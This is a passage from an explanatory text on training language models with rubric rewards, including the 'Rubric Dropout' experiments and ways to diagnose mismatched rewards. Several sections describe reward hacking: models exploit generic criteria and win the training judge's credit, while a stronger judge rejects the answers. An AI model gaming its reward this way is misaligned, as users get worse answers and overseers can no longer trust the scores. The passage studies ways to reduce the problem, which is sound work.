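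The rubrics mostly rewarded adding content. Criteria that require an answer to contain something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about correctness or about leaving things out carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of content criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The ProRubric experiments on medical answers had found similar damage.

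This doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline, since the researchers did not retrain with a balanced rubric. They also ran each set-up only once. The strong judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and reduced it by more in science. To help catch problems that no criterion mentions, the summarizer's designer should regularly show the user an old and a new summary of the same report, without scores, and ask which is more useful.

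### Leaving out criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested removing a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. The remaining criteria are the same for all answers in a group, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one generic criterion, such as opening every answer with a list, then earns a reward only some of the time.

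The researchers trained three sizes of model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored their answers to separate test questions. The table shows the stronger judge's average score late in training (steps 400 to 600).

| Model size | Medicine: none dropped | 30% | 50% | Science: none dropped | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
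| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

For the largest model, dropping half the criteria also reduced the share that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected, from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. Scores on the training questions barely changed. Dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping nothing, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most also did worse than no change.

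Dropout slows the decline without stopping it. The largest model's science score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Its peak without dropout was 67.5, well above the late score of any version in the table. Stopping training at the right moment would therefore have helped more than dropout, but that requires a trustworthy signal, such as a stronger judge. Dropout needs no extra calls to a judge, and its advantage persisted with longer training. Each condition had only one run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

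Rubrics often state the same requirement several times. If three criteria require clear organization and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and kept or dropped each group as a whole, which improved the results further in both subjects and at every model size.

A designer should exempt essential checks from dropout. If the summarizer's check for invented figures is missing half the time, a wrong full summary earns 1 on half the steps and −3 on the others, or −1 on average. Ignoring time, the summarizer then needs only 50% confidence, instead of 75%, to submit a summary rather than an empty page.

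### Tracing a failed test to its cause

When the reward scores another summary above the one the user prefers, the designer should check the judge's verdicts first, because every later calculation depends on them. If the judge credited a finding that the summary doesn't contain, the designer should narrow the criterion or use a better judge.

If the verdicts are right, the designer asks the user why they made that choice. The user may care about something the reward doesn't measure, such as caveats, or may have used "fast" to mean a short wait for the first paragraph. In that case the designer misread the sentence, and new weights won't help.

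If the reward measures the right things, the designer collects all the user's choices and looks for numbers that fit them, for example with a linear program. If there are any, the designer can adopt them and repeat the earlier tests. Otherwise, the rule for combining the scores has to change, as it did when no single weight for the easy parts fitted the user's answers.
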